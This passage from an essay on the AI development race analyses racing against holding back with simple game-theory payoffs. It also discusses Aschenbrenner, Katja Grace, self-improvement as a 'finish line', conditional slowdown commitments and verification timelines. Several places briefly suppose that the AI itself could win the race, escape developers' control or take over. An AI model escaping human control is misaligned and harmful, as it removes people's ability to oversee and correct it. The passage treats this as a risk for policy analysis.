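Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row. But a country still loses nothing by racing there, and gains something if it has the slightest doubt about its rival. Holding back is worthwhile only in the last row, so the argument depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation. They do not estimate how likely cooperation is, and they admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing it.

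Another argument for their conclusion requires less optimism. In a footnote, they suggest that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between two countries were worth −1 instead of 1, then in the third row, holding back would be better than racing whenever the rival might race. But this argument works only if the second racer adds a lot of danger. If the first racer would cause most of the danger anyway, holding back is also worth far less than 0.

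The best defence of racing is that the rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, because they do not think any country is certain to race. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that secret breakouts are too tempting would reject that view, and the paper gives them no further argument against racing.

Aschenbrenner also defended racing as a way to be careful later. A country with "a healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States got that far, that a monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator inside America, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. The last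 objection is probably the most damaging in practice. The plan requires a government to stop when it is winning, which will be difficult for one that has justified every earlier decision by the need to win.

### Whether hurrying helps the one who hurries

The AI researcher Katja Grace makes a more basic objection. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) considered the prospect that someone will build a machine that takes over the world. Grace thought that trying to prevent anyone from building such machines while nobody knew how dangerous they were was at least as obvious as the common proposal to build a safer one first. In *Time* the next year, Grace argued that hurrying might not serve even a selfish actor. One side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of this one may be the AI, in which case the side that built it first has gained nothing.

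Grace compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person reasons that, although running might break the ice, Bob may run anyway, and more clumsily.

This person is making a mistake in some cases, such as the following one. Suppose only two people are crossing. Arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 8, arriving together is worth 9 each, and falling in is worth 0. The ice holds if both walk, has a 20 percent chance of breaking if one runs, and has a 40 percent chance if both do. If the other person walks, walking has an expected value of 9 and running 8. If the other person runs, walking has an expected value of 6.4 and running 5.4, so a completely selfish person would walk whatever the other did.

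If arriving second is worth only 2, and arriving together 6, the answer reverses and running is better whatever the other does. It is worth 8 against 6 for walking if the other walks, and 3.6 against 1.6 if the other runs. The danger has not changed, but arriving second is now nearly as bad as drowning. The answer also depends on how much danger a second runner adds. With the original prizes, if the ice is no more likely to break under two runners than under one, running becomes the better reply to a runner (7.2 against 6.4), and the two are in an assurance game.

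Grace refutes the common inference that hurrying must be in one's interest because others are hurrying, but has not shown that hurrying is always a mistake. By Grace's own account, whether it is a mistake depends partly on how bad it is to come second and how much the danger rises when more parties speed up. *The Selfish Moratorium* makes the same point about states, arguing that a moratorium is no sacrifice if losing control would be bad enough.

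Grace also notes that the racers are not the only people at risk. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but an investor or researcher who hopes for a fortune may care a great deal. Second place may have a payoff of 2 for them, but it has a payoff of 8 for everyone else.

### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because AI development has no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the space race. A leader in AI gains only a temporary advantage, since rivals copy its advances. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Competitors changed direction just from knowing that the approach worked, and DeepSeek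 released a similar model four months later.

Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, which require factories and practical know-how that a rival cannot download. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and people who change jobs.

If they are right, the second and third assumptions are much weaker, because second place is also temporary. A country that slows down for six months and falls behind can catch up by the same methods its rival used. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei a related question: on which capabilities must America lead, by how much, and for how long? Bauschard still agrees with him that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, so competition can matter even if it has no end point.

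The best reply is that self-improving AI would create a finish line. Suppose capability doubles every six months. A rival six months behind then has half the leader's capability. If AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month, a rival six months behind has only a sixty-fourth. Arbel and Tokson answer that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity would limit self-improvement, and that rivals would soon begin it too. But rivals who begin six months late would stay at a sixty-fourth of the leader's capability for as long as the doubling continued. Since Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026, METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled in speed, which makes the finish-line argument harder to dismiss. Even if that argument is right, racing is not safe, because self-improvement is also the process that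 developers most fear losing control of.

### Two ways of being wrong

Nobody knows exactly how fixed the race is, so anyone who acts on a view of it risks one of two mistakes:

| Mistake | What the actor does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Treating a fixed constraint as a choice** | Holds back, though rivals would carry on regardless | A wasted sacrifice, perhaps with a worse actor in the lead |
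| **Treating a choice as a fixed constraint** | Hurries, though rivals would have slowed down too | Avoidable danger and a lost chance to agree |

Let p be the probability that the constraint is fixed, S the harm from a wasted sacrifice, and D the harm from avoidable danger. Holding back has the lower expected harm if p is less than D/(S + D). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, an actor should hold back unless it is more than 50 percent sure that the constraint is fixed. If the avoidable danger is nine times as harmful as the wasted sacrifice, it should hold back unless it is more than 90 percent sure.

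It is also easier to discover that rivals won't follow a slowdown than to discover that they would have. A company that slows down learns within months whether its rivals follow, but a company that hurries because it assumes they wouldn't follow never finds out, and its rivals' haste will seem to confirm the assumption. Constraints can also loosen while people still treat them as fixed. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for nuclear tests in 1963, but in 1987, as *Who Can Say No?* notes, they let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

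**For a company**, S depends mainly on the length of the delay. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. That may be true of an open-ended pause, especially for a company with large bills to pay. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But the warning does not apply to a delay shorter than the company's lead. Wrongly assuming that it has no choice is probably the worse mistake for a rich company considering a delay of a few weeks, though a wasted sacrifice could be worse for a company considering a year's halt with a reckless rival close behind.

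A company also has an incentive to misjudge this. Suppose a wasted delay would cost it $1 billion, while avoidable danger would cause an expected $20 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $1 billion. If it counts only its own losses, it should delay when it is less than 50 percent sure that the race is fixed, but if it counts everyone's, that threshold rises to about 95 percent. Executives who sincerely believe that they have no choice may be using the 50 percent threshold without noticing.

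**For an employee**, the answer depends on the action being considered. If a junior researcher is thinking of resigning alone, giving up the job for nothing is the more likely and more serious mistake, especially if the replacement worries less about the danger. Asking colleagues what they would be prepared to do has almost no downside, and their answers show how fixed the constraint is. Wrongly assuming that nothing can change is a much more serious mistake for a senior researcher whom 49 others would follow.

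**A legislator** can bind every American company, so even if a law's restrictions achieve nothing, they will not put a less careful American company in the lead. The law might still help a foreign company, and it might hurt savers, because roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to a July report by Axios.

Two recent analyses suggest that legislators overestimate how much ground the United States would lose to foreign developers by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing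 power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies could not. Even if three American companies split their country's total equally, each would still have three times as much as a single Chinese project. Parrack also lists the objection that export controls could fail, which would shrink the advantage.

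If these figures are right, a legislator considering moderate limits risks more by wrongly assuming there is no choice than by wrongly assuming there is one. The reverse is true of a long American halt that China ignores, if a small lead really does bring decisive power. Preparatory measures such as tracking chips have little downside whether or not there is a choice, and a legislature that delays them may lose whatever choice it has.

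### "We will slow if they do"

A conditional commitment, in which a company promises to slow down if its rivals do, seems to avoid both the mistake of slowing down alone and the mistake of racing when rivals would have agreed to slow down. In an assurance game, a self-interested company has reason to keep this promise, because it does best when everyone slows down. In a prisoner's dilemma it would gain by breaking the promise, so the promise would have to be binding.

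Such a promise is stronger evidence that a company wants to slow down when the condition is more likely to be met. Suppose slowing down would cost the company $5 billion. If the condition has a 1 percent chance of being met, the promise has an expected cost of $50 million, which a company with no wish to slow down might pay for the good publicity. At 40 percent, the expected cost is $2 billion, and a company that intended to keep its word would make the promise only if it wanted a slowdown.

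It therefore matters a lot who else must agree before the promise applies. By mid-September 2026, Trump had refused a slowdown and, as Alberto recounts, the Chinese side had dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". A promise that depended on both governments committed its maker to almost nothing that autumn. It would have meant more if it had depended only on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, because their leaders had just said they agreed.

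When a company offers to slow down on a condition, what it does about that condition is also evidence of whether the offer is sincere. According to Fudan University, Anthropic followed its June offer by announcing plans to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to work out how a pause could operate, which makes the condition easier to meet. If a company offered to slow down under a verified agreement but lobbied against verification, that would show the offer was insincere.

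If every company waits for the others to go first, a common starting date can end the wait. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined, so no country had to begin alone. Companies could likewise sign an agreement whose limit takes effect a fixed time after, say, four of the five largest have signed.

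One side can also go first and continue only if the others follow. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within two months. This approach can also fail, as an earlier informal halt did in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. But the first mover gives up little if the first step is short, and acting is better evidence of willingness than an offer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who seemed to have something similar in mind when he wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

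Any promise of this kind also depends on how quickly each side can respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause that both sides honour, so a secret advance takes less and less time. If cheating would take 24 months at first, it would take 12 after computing power doubled and six after it doubled again. Two governments that needed nine months to discover a violation and respond would no longer be safe after the second doubling. To keep the promise believable, they would have to speed up their monitoring or limit the growth of computing power as well.
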